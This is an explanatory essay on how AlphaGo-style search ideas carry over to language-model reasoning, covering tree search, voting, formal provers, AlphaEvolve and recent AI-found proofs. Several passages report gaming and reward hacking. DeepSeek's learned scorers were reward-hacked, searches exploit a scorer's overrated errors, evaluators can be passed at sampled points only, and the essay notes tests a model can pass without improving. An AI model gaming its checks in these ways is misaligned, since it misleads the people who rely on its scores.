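A search can turn a scorer's rare mistakes into frequent ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program keeps the highest-scoring attempt. The scorer ranks right answers above nearly all wrong ones, but one attempt in 200 contains a kind of error that it scores above right answers.

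| Attempts compared | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 1% |

At first, more attempts help because one of them is likely to be right. After that, they mostly add chances to find text that the scorer consistently overrates. KataGo's failure to protect its rings also came from consistently wrong evaluations, but an opponent had to steer the game towards them. A search for the highest-scoring text needs no opponent to find such errors, because it selects whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved.

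Ugadiarov and Kuratov (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, observed such a decline in accuracy when they gave a larger budget to an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They kept the same model but replaced the selection rule with the one from Gumbel AlphaZero, which draws a handful of candidates and drops the weaker ones in stages. Accuracy then rose with the budget, reaching 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game of 24 at budgets where the original search got worse. Most of the improvement came from dropping candidates in stages.

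The scorer isn't always the only source of error, because AlphaGo's formula can send most of the visits to whichever candidate scores well early. A search over text with a small budget may end before correcting this. Eliminating candidates in stages gives each survivor the same number of simulations before the next cut.

### The size of the tree

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible texts of 1,000 tokens, while Go has about 10^360 lines of play. DeepSeek's researchers attribute some of their difficulties with tree search to text's larger search space, but the raw count makes text look much harder to search than it is.

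Almost all of those texts are gibberish, to which a language model gives practically no probability. If its uncertainty at each token amounts, on average, to a choice between two equally likely options, there are 2^1,000 plausible texts, or about 10^301. Counting only plausible moves shrinks Go's tree too. With five plausible moves per turn and 150 turns, there are about 10^105 plausible games. Text still has the larger tree, but no computer could list either one, and AlphaGo did not search by listing every game.

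Many of the plausible texts also give the same solution in different words, so there are far fewer distinct ideas than branches.

Most importantly, text has no opponent. A winning move in Go has to work against every reply, but a question needs only one right answer, and a huge number of texts may contain it. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five needs five attempts on average, whether the tree holds 10^360 texts or 10^5000. The program still has to recognize the right answer, which is usually the harder part.

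### Tree search before reasoning models

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known early method in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). One of their tests was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) works. A puzzle takes three steps, because each operation replaces two numbers with one.

At every step, their program had GPT-4 propose possible operations. It then asked GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, kept the five most promising options and continued from those. This tree search is simpler than AlphaGo's, with no visit counts or averages. It solved 74% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 writing an ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. Even when GPT-4 wrote 100 chains per puzzle, generating about as many tokens as the tree search, at least one chain was correct for only 49%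 of the puzzles.

The puzzle suits search unusually well because each step has few options, the tree is only three levels deep, and a dead end is often easy to spot. For example, if only 1 and 2 are left, they can't make 24. Writing an essay or answering a legal question has none of these advantages.

Xidong Feng and colleagues came closer to DeepMind's design in *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023). They trained a value function instead of prompting the model for an evaluation, and used it to search trees up to 64 levels deep.

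Researchers have since tried the approach on many tasks. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) covers work on hardware design code, document retrieval and product recommendations in conversation. Mathematics suits the approach especially well because a program can compare a final answer with the known one.

rStar-Math is among the strongest results of this kind. Each step consists of a piece of reasoning and Python code that carries it out, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run. With this search, a model of 7 billion parameters solved 53.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, the competition for strong high-school students. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 44.6%, and its o1-mini solved 56.7%.

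A longer search added little. On the MATH benchmark, the trained model scored 89.4% with eight search trajectories per problem and 90.0% with 64.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

In January 2025, the same month rStar-Math appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among the approaches that failed.

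DeepSeek's researchers list three problems with process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because people label too slowly and models label unreliably. Finally, training against a learned scorer led to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without reasoning better. The researchers found these scorers useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but found that the benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

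Their tree search copied AlphaGo's training loop. The program searched for answers using a pretrained value model as a guide. The team then trained both the value model and the language model on the results and repeated the process. To keep the tree manageable, they limited the number of continuations at each point, but the search got stuck among those few options. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train well enough for the loop to keep improving.

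DeepSeek found that tree search can improve a model's answers if a good value model already exists, but that it was difficult to use search to make the model better round after round. The company says its failures don't prove the methods can't work. It gives no scores or budgets for these experiments, so outsiders can't judge how close the experiments came to working.

rStar-Math did improve over four rounds, so the loop is possible at least for a small model on problems with known answers. But a comparison with DeepSeek's own small models suggests that it wasn't the best use of the computation. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. That model solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt with no tree, while rStar-Math's model, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, needed 64 search trajectories to reach 53.3%. The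 comparison favors DeepSeek, whose small model learned from a far larger one. Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided a stronger teacher.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (July 2025) returns to process rewards with a scorer that evaluates the long thinking part of a reasoning model's output and ignores the short summary at the end. It assumes that the summary is consistent with the thinking, so better reasoning depends mainly on better thinking. The paper and DeepSeek both deal mainly with mathematics, but they disagree about whether step scores are worth having in reinforcement learning.

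### Language models that play board games

Tree search works well for language models when the text describes a board game. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games written as text. Given a position, the model lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. It learned its chess estimates from the engine Stockfish.

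Schultz and colleagues then added an AlphaZero-style search. In chess, the search relied on the model, not on supplied rules, to predict the board after each move, the legal replies and whether the game was over. The model was right more than 99% of the time, including on randomly generated boards that would never come up in play. If its output was badly formatted, the search marked that branch as worthless and explored others.

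| Simulations per move | Chess Elo |
|---|---|
| none | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its strongest setting | 3,474 |

The ratings with search are approximate because Schultz and colleagues tied their scale to fast games, which the model would be too slow to play with search. Search also added 244 Elo points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex with a hundred simulations.

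Unlike ordinary text, these games have clearly separate moves, rules that determine when play ends, and an engine that can label any number of positions for the value estimate. The paper leaves open how to design a good value function for general conversation. Its model can't hold a conversation because it was trained only on games.

In a second experiment, Schultz and colleagues removed the separate search program. They wrote out small minimax trees as text, including the evaluations and the values passed back up the tree, and trained the model to produce such trees. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and it played better when the prompt asked for a bigger tree. In one example, it initially gave its highest rating to a move that didn't win. After writing out the three best lines one step further, it switched to the only winning move.

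So a language model can carry out a real tree search inside a single text. This one had been trained on many worked examples of exactly that procedure, unlike DeepSeek's model.

### Longer chains of thought

DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. It gave the model each question in a template with a place to think and a place to answer, sampled 16 answers per question, and rewarded only the finished answers. It did not score intermediate steps or search a tree. The answers grew longer during training, and the model's scores jumped near the end, when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

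During training, the model began to write "wait" much more often, then go back over earlier steps or try a different method. Nobody programmed this behavior. Outputs that included it were presumably right more often, so training made it more likely.

The method depended on a strong starting model. It brought no meaningful progress with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, because they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It worked with models of 32 billion parameters or more. AlphaGo's search also achieved little without good networks to guide it.

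R1 thinks longer on harder problems. In DeepSeek's tests on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, which answered directly, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. AlphaGo also thought longer when its search had not settled on a move, but a fixed rule triggered the extra time.

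OpenAI had reported a similar relationship for o1, the first widely known reasoning model. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) report that o1's AIME accuracy rose with more computation, both in training and per question, and connect this result with AlphaGo and with Jones's measurements of how search can replace training in board games.

### In what sense a chain of thought is a search

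Dwarkesh asks Jang whether language models already learn to do tree search when they try an approach, see that it fails, and go back. Jang agrees that their output looks like human reasoning and that the models don't need an explicit tree to produce it.

The description is partly right. A chain of thought on a geometry problem might set up coordinates, arrive at a negative length, abandon the calculation and succeed with similar triangles. The model has tried two alternatives, evaluated one as bad and switched to the other, which is what a search does. It also rejected the first attempt before finishing it, much as a value network evaluates a position before the game ends.

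AlphaGo, though, stored every branch it had explored, with its statistics, and could return to any of them exactly as it was. A chain of thought only gets longer, so after the model gives up on the coordinates, the failed calculation stays in the text and influences every later token. This can help, because the model may have learned something about the problem from the failure, whereas AlphaGo's branches shared little beyond their averages. It can also hurt, and DeepSeek reports that R1's chains sometimes stay trapped in a wrong line of reasoning.

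A chain of thought also has no visit counts. AlphaGo's formula kept raising a neglected move's bonus until the search tried it, but a language model has no similar mechanism to make it return to an idea it dropped too early. It may write 10,000 tokens on one approach and 50 on another without any record of the imbalance.

The model also doesn't average its evaluations. When AlphaGo found a strong reply deep in the tree, a fixed rule lowered the average of every move that led there. In a chain, a late discovery changes the assessment of an early step only if the model writes that it does, or if its internal computations take it into account. More may happen inside the network than the text shows, as in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues examined, but that isn't a stored tree either.

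AlphaGo could also stop searching at any moment and play its most-visited move, whereas a chain of thought that reaches its token limit may not contain an answer.

*TsuGO* (2026) tests how well such chains search in Go itself. It gives reasoning models life-and-death problems, local puzzles in which the player must save or kill a group of stones, and measures how efficiently their chains search as well as how often they are right. One of the models, Kimi-K2.5, solved between 28% and 52% of the easy problems and between 11% and 28% of the medium ones, depending on the setting. A conventional search with a small budget of 200 did worse, solving between 5% and 33% of the easy problems.

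A model may also be able to learn a search without writing it out. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (2025) describes a second language model that learns to choose responses as an AlphaZero-like search would in the long run. It needs no separate scorer, and in mathematical reasoning and planning it beat models that used an explicit tree search.

### Many attempts at once

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to have the model answer it many times independently and choose one of the answers. A program can take the most common answer, which needs no scorer. It can also use a learned scorer, with the risks described above, or a checker if the task allows one.

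DeepSeek compared single attempts with a vote among 64 attempts on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| R1's small Qwen model, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1's small Llama model, 8 billion parameters | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Voting raised the small reasoning models' scores by about 30 points and GPT-4o's by only four. The right answer wins a vote if it is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different numbers, a vote among 64 attempts will almost always succeed. If 10% are right and 30% make the same mistake, the vote will almost always fail, and adding attempts makes failure more likely. GPT-4o's results suggest that its most common answer was wrong on most of these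 problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* offers another explanation, that independent attempts can't build on each other. It reports that 16 attempts by GPT-4o use more tokens than one by R1 but barely improve the result. Both explanations may be right, but results from the small models show that independent attempts can be very effective when each is a long chain of thought.

The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so R1's 86.7% means the vote got 26 right. At least one of the 64 attempts was right on 27 problems, so a perfect way of choosing among them would have gained only one more. R1 never found the answer to the other three. A search that uses earlier attempts to guide new ones might still help, and DeepSeek mentions tree search as a possible complement to R1's reasoning.

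Sampling independent attempts and taking a vote resembles the Go programs from before 2006, which averaged random games without a tree. AlphaGo also chose the option with the highest count, but its visits went to moves that had done well so far, while votes only measure how often the model gives each answer. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct, just as the average of many rollouts settles on the fast policy's win rate.

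### Deep Think

Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Hassabis attributes this to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo" but doesn't describe the approach.

When Google DeepMind announced the result in July 2025, it described a technique called parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before answering. Unlike a vote, this lets the model use what it finds in one line of thought to help another. The announcement doesn't specify whether the system keeps a tree, scores partial solutions, or uses earlier results to decide where to continue.

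The phrase could therefore mean several things. Deep Think spends much more computation on hard questions than on easy ones and considers alternatives before committing to one, and AlphaGo did both. Google DeepMind also trained both systems with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI and DeepSeek could say much the same of their reasoning models, and DeepSeek's did not use tree search. Until Google DeepMind publishes the method, the claim is evidence of where its researchers got their ideas, but not evidence that Monte Carlo tree search works on mathematical prose.

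Jang suspects that AlphaGo's selection rule is too greedy for language and would favor thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem. He leaves open whether forward search will return for language models, but thinks mathematics is a better candidate for it than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look promising.

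## Problems with an exact checker: proofs and programs

In formal mathematics, a search can return exactly to any earlier step, and a program can check for certain whether the search has succeeded. Mathematicians write formal proofs as code for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Most recent AI work on formal proofs uses the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, a large volunteer-written library of mathematics in Lean.

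### A proof as a game for one player

A user builds a proof in Lean with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the goal, and Lean shows what is left to prove. Three tactics are enough to prove that the square of an odd number is odd:

1. The first writes the odd number *n* as 2k + 1, where *k* is a whole number.
2. The second proposes that *n*² is twice 2k² + 2k, plus one. The goal is now (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
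3. The third does the routine algebra. Nothing is left to prove, so Lean accepts the theorem.

If the second tactic had proposed 2k² + k, Lean would still have accepted it and shown the new goal, (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + k) + 1. But for k = 1 the left side is 9 and the right side is 7, so no later tactic can complete the proof. Lean can accept a tactic that makes the proof impossible to finish, just as the rules of Go allow moves that lose the game. A program searching for proofs therefore needs priors and a value estimate, much as a Go program does.

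The position is the exact list of remaining goals, which a program can save and return to. *Reap* (2026) describes a prover that runs its whole tree search inside Lean this way. It tries a tactic under a time limit, adds the result to the tree only if the tactic runs, and restores the saved state before trying another. When it finds a proof, it replays the chosen tactics from the original statement and has Lean check the result again.

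Proofs are harder than Go in other respects. The second tactic above could have contained any formula, so there is no list of legal moves. A Go game ends with a winner, whereas a failed proof search may mean that the theorem is false, the theorem is hard, or the search stopped too early. A search can also go in circles, for example by rewriting a + b as b + a and back again, so the open-source prover in *NanoProof* (2026) tests for cycles. And because there is no opponent, a prover can't generate its own training problems by self-play.

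### What AlphaProof took from AlphaZero

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, which is fair, though DeepMind had to change or add to every part.

| Part | From AlphaZero | Changed or added |
|---|---|---|
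| Proposer | a network that suggests moves | a pretrained language model that writes tactics as text |
| Value estimate | a learned judgment of each position | an estimate of the work left, instead of the chance of winning |
| Tree search | simulations guided by priors, averages and visit counts | branches that the program must all prove |
| Training | learning from the program's own searches | millions of translated problems in place of self-play games |
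| Training on the problem at hand | nothing | new variants of the problem, made while working on it |

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search that picks its next step with a PUCT formula, from the same family as AlphaGo's selection rule. The main change to the tree is for tactics that split a goal. Induction, for example, leaves two goals, one for the first number and one for the step from each number to the next, and a proof needs both. A split resembles the opponent's turn in Go, where a plan works only if it has an answer to every reply.

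Averaging would mislead a search when a tactic splits a proof into several goals, because all of them must be proved. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need 2 and 14 more steps, and another leaves a single goal that needs 12. The two goals average 8 steps, which looks better than 12, but proving both takes 16. Provers of this type therefore treat splits as a separate kind of node in the tree. Reap's values estimate how much search remains, and a higher value means less work is left.

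Splits also make credit assignment easier. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies a similar search to the analysis of security protocols, collects finished parts of a proof while the search is still running and trains on them. A proved subgoal is itself a theorem, so it is sound training data even if the rest of the proof is never completed, whereas no part of a lost Go game is guaranteed to be sound. The system also merges identical states that it reaches by different routes, which is easy because they are represented identically in code.

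To replace self-play, DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the model translated around one million problems. Over several weeks, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and DeepMind trained AlphaProof's language model on every proof that Lean verified. Translation errors do limited damage at this stage. A proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct proof, and if the error makes the statement false, the program can learn from disproving it.

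### Learning during the contest

AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed during a match, but AlphaProof's changed while it worked on a hard problem. It generated variations of the problem, searched for proofs of them, trained on the proofs it found, and repeated this until it could prove the original. *DeepMind’s latest*, an Ars Technica article from November 2025, notes that AlphaZero had nothing like this.

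A model that can't prove a theorem gets no reward for trying, but it can learn from variations that are easier to prove. For a statement about all whole numbers, these can include special cases, weaker versions and closely related statements, and a few successes are enough to start learning. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) gave another reason to train on a single problem. Separate attempts at a proof share nothing, and branches of a search tree share only the steps before they split. Updating the weights lets the program use what it learns in one branch in every later attempt.

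DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

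Students had nine hours for all six problems, split into two equal sessions. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the other three they solved, eight times as long as students had for the whole contest. The quick one was probably the geometry problem, since AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds, and the slow ones were probably the three that AlphaProof solved. The result was a milestone for what a program could prove, but DeepMind had not matched students under contest conditions.

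The design also works to some extent with much less computation. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test set, which consists mostly of competition problems written in Lean.

### AlphaEvolve

A proof is either complete or not, but many useful programs can be better or worse by degrees. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for programs with a high score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a first working program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

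1. It takes programs from a database of earlier ones and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores the new program.
4. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it joins the database.

In AlphaEvolve, the database takes the place of AlphaGo's tree. AlphaEvolve scores only complete programs, so it needs no value network for half-finished ones, and a poor new program doesn't lower the score of the one it came from. AlphaGo's exploration bonus for neglected moves has a rough counterpart in rules that keep the population of programs varied. One such rule keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, so that a different approach can stay in the database while it still scores lower.

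In another difference from AlphaProof, the language model never learns from the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which builds on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, stresses that all the discovery happens at inference time, with pretrained models.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes eight multiplications by the school method, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Large matrices can be split into 4 × 4 blocks repeatedly, so the saving compounds. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices,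 splitting five times takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Computers also spend time on additions and memory access, so the running time doesn't fall by the same proportion.

Hassabis calls the discovery AlphaEvolve's own "Move 37 moment". The comparison works in that both searches found something experts had overlooked, but the matrix method is much easier to verify. Anyone can multiply out its formulas and compare them with the definition of matrix multiplication, whereas the case for move 37 rests on the judgment of stronger Go programs.

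DeepMind had already tried AlphaZero's tree search on this problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, a program that treated each multiplication as a move in a one-player game. It got down to 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but didn't beat 49 for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve did better with a looser search, but it also had far stronger language models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether searching with a population is better than searching a tree.

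*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains a way to get more out of each call to the language model. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, instead of programs that write one down. The language model, the compute-intensive part, then runs once to improve a search strategy, and an ordinary computer can use that strategy to try a great many candidates.

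### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

By autumn 2026, language models were solving problems far beyond the Olympiad. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

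OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran groups of agents that could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The company asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

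The solution arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The agents used about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million per agent if the group of 10,000 used them all. The per-agent figure is about 1,500 times what DeepSeek's R1 averaged on a competition problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

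This was a search in the broad sense, since the system pursued many approaches and moved resources towards the promising ones. But there is no tree of positions, visit count or learned value estimate in the published account. Researchers made the largest allocation decision themselves, after seeing the result on the simpler problem. Passing on the best ideas resembles AlphaEvolve's population more than AlphaGo's tree. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work, how they judged unfinished arguments, or whether they used Lean before the last 17 hours, so it is unclear what role the exact checker played during the search.

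Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the agents also didn't start from nothing. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been developing that approach with language models for about a year. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumor turned out to stem from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November.

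### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function that controls how the prime numbers are spread out takes the value zero. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper.

Nobody could read that much code in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains how. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, in a form that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several separately written checkers then accepted the exported proof, including two that have been proved unable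 to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent run over all 175,187 files found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Much less is public about how Claude found the argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which gives a timeline of ideas from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising analogy, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The announcement doesn't describe a search algorithm, so it gives no grounds for crediting the proof to AlphaGo's method.

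Anthropic had published more about an earlier result, from August 2026. An unreleased Claude model raised the share of the function's zeros known to lie in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 unsuccessful ideas, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and wrote 31 million tokens in all. This was a lot of trial and error, again with no sign of a stored tree.

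How agents work together can matter as much as which model they use. Claude agents also wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a known theorem that mathematicians had been formalizing by hand. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents failed at first, then succeeded with the same weights once they had a platform for coordinating their work. Using the same model makes this a cleaner comparison than most, but it covers only one project.

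### Counterexamples and proofs

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), a Cambridge mathematician who had helped to grade AlphaProof's Olympiad answers, observes that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved by August 2026 were solved by counterexamples, single objects that break a general claim. He adds that models can also prove difficult statements, and that the pattern is hard to define. Vinogradov's theorem, for example, says that every odd number beyond some threshold is a sum of three primes. Formally, proving it means finding one object, the threshold, but nobody would call that a counterexample.

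The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* suggests that the pattern arises because a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample needs only one object, which repeated guessing can find. This explanation fits AlphaEvolve well, because a quick calculation can check each candidate, which makes repeated guessing practical. It fits the famous results less well. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a counterexample to the claim that flows always stay smooth, but it takes a long proof to establish that this particular flow breaks down, which makes repeated guessing less practical.

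The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit the pattern, since its proof had to rule out every zero off the critical line. Gowers had expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. He had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce a great many results. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 results at once two months later.

### Where the checker stops helping

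Lean can verify a proof, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. On the natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim that *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a* is false there. A mistranslation can also make a statement too easy to prove, which is more dangerous. If the assumptions in a translated problem contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a search rewarded for finished proofs will soon find a one-line proof. The Riemann proof avoided this because the statement was older than the proof and many experts had read it, but the statement of a new research question has not had that scrutiny.

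Checkers can also have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, looked for cheating in Claude's version because people had recently found errors in Lean that could let a false proof through. The checks on the Riemann proof ran on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Precautions like these make an undetected error very unlikely.

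AlphaEvolve's evaluators are easier to exploit because a person writes a new one for each task. If an evaluator tests an inequality at 1,000 points, a program can satisfy it at all of them and violate it in between, and the search can take advantage of this as it would a learned scorer's mistakes. A better evaluator can often prevent this, for instance by requiring a proof for the whole range.

A checker also rewards only what it checks. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, so it accepts 17 million unreadable lines as readily as an elegant page. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, a 265-page working draft written with three AI systems, still reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions whose proofs it leaves to the Lean code.

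Most questions have no checker. No program can certify that a legal brief is persuasive, a diagnosis wise or a business plan sound, and people often learn the answer months later, if ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both could be right about different parts of AI research. A program can measure exactly how fast a piece of training code runs, but judging whether a new model is more useful or more honest depends on tests that a model can learn to pass without improving in either way.

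## The dispute over whether language models reason

In early October 2026, a month after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Thore Graepel argued in MIT Technology Review that large language models (LLMs) don't reason. Graepel was one of AlphaGo's main authors and had left Google DeepMind that summer. His essay, *Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason*, gives AlphaGo as its example of a machine that did reason.

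### Graepel's argument

*AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 ("heart of the machine"), describes in detail Graepel's essay and the replies to it on the social network X. Graepel begins with move 37, which he thinks people wrongly remember as a flash of machine intuition. The move's prior probability was so low that a program relying on intuition alone would have passed it over. AlphaGo played it because its search compared what would follow from the candidate moves.

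The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into a fast, effortless System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Graepel describes AlphaGo's networks as its System 1 and its search as its System 2, and thinks neither could have produced move 37 alone.

A language model, in his view, is all System 1. He accepts that chains of thought bring real improvements, especially in mathematics and code. But the model writes the intermediate steps by the same next-token prediction as the answer, so a chain of thought makes the intuition longer without adding a separate mechanism to test it. He makes three charges:

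- A language model keeps no explicit record of its beliefs. Nobody can look up which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each, or which questions are still open.
- It doesn't separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, because both are in the same weights.
- It often makes up its explanations afterwards. It reaches an answer in one way and describes another.

Graepel is mainly worried about medicine, engineering and science. Someone who discovers a wrong diagnosis needs to know whether the inference, the evidence or an assumption was at fault. In ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a short Japanese summary under his byline, he also says people should be able to verify how an AI reached its conclusions in such fields.

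Graepel bases his proposal on AlphaGo's tree, which recorded everything the search had considered. A general reasoning system would keep a similar record of claims, marked as established, doubtful, ruled out or open. It would reason by taking actions that change this record, such as drawing a conclusion, splitting up a problem or choosing the next question or experiment, which Graepel considers the most important. Language models would suggest actions, operate tools and help judge whether the evidence supports a claim. A separate referee would score each action by how much uncertainty it removed, and the system would revise a belief only when the evidence justified it.

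### The replies

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, praised the essay and added that real reasoning has to involve search, which language models can't do.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all three charges also apply to people. People have no readable list of their beliefs, their brains don't keep knowledge separate from the machinery that uses it, and they make up reasons afterwards. Duvenaud asked whether he himself could reason by this standard.

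Graepel answered that people reason poorly unaided, do much better with pen and paper, and become excellent reasoners only by strictly following the scientific method, whose structure guards against cognitive biases. Duvenaud replied that language models with similar tools should then count as real reasoners too, and asked whether Graepel planned to build such systems.

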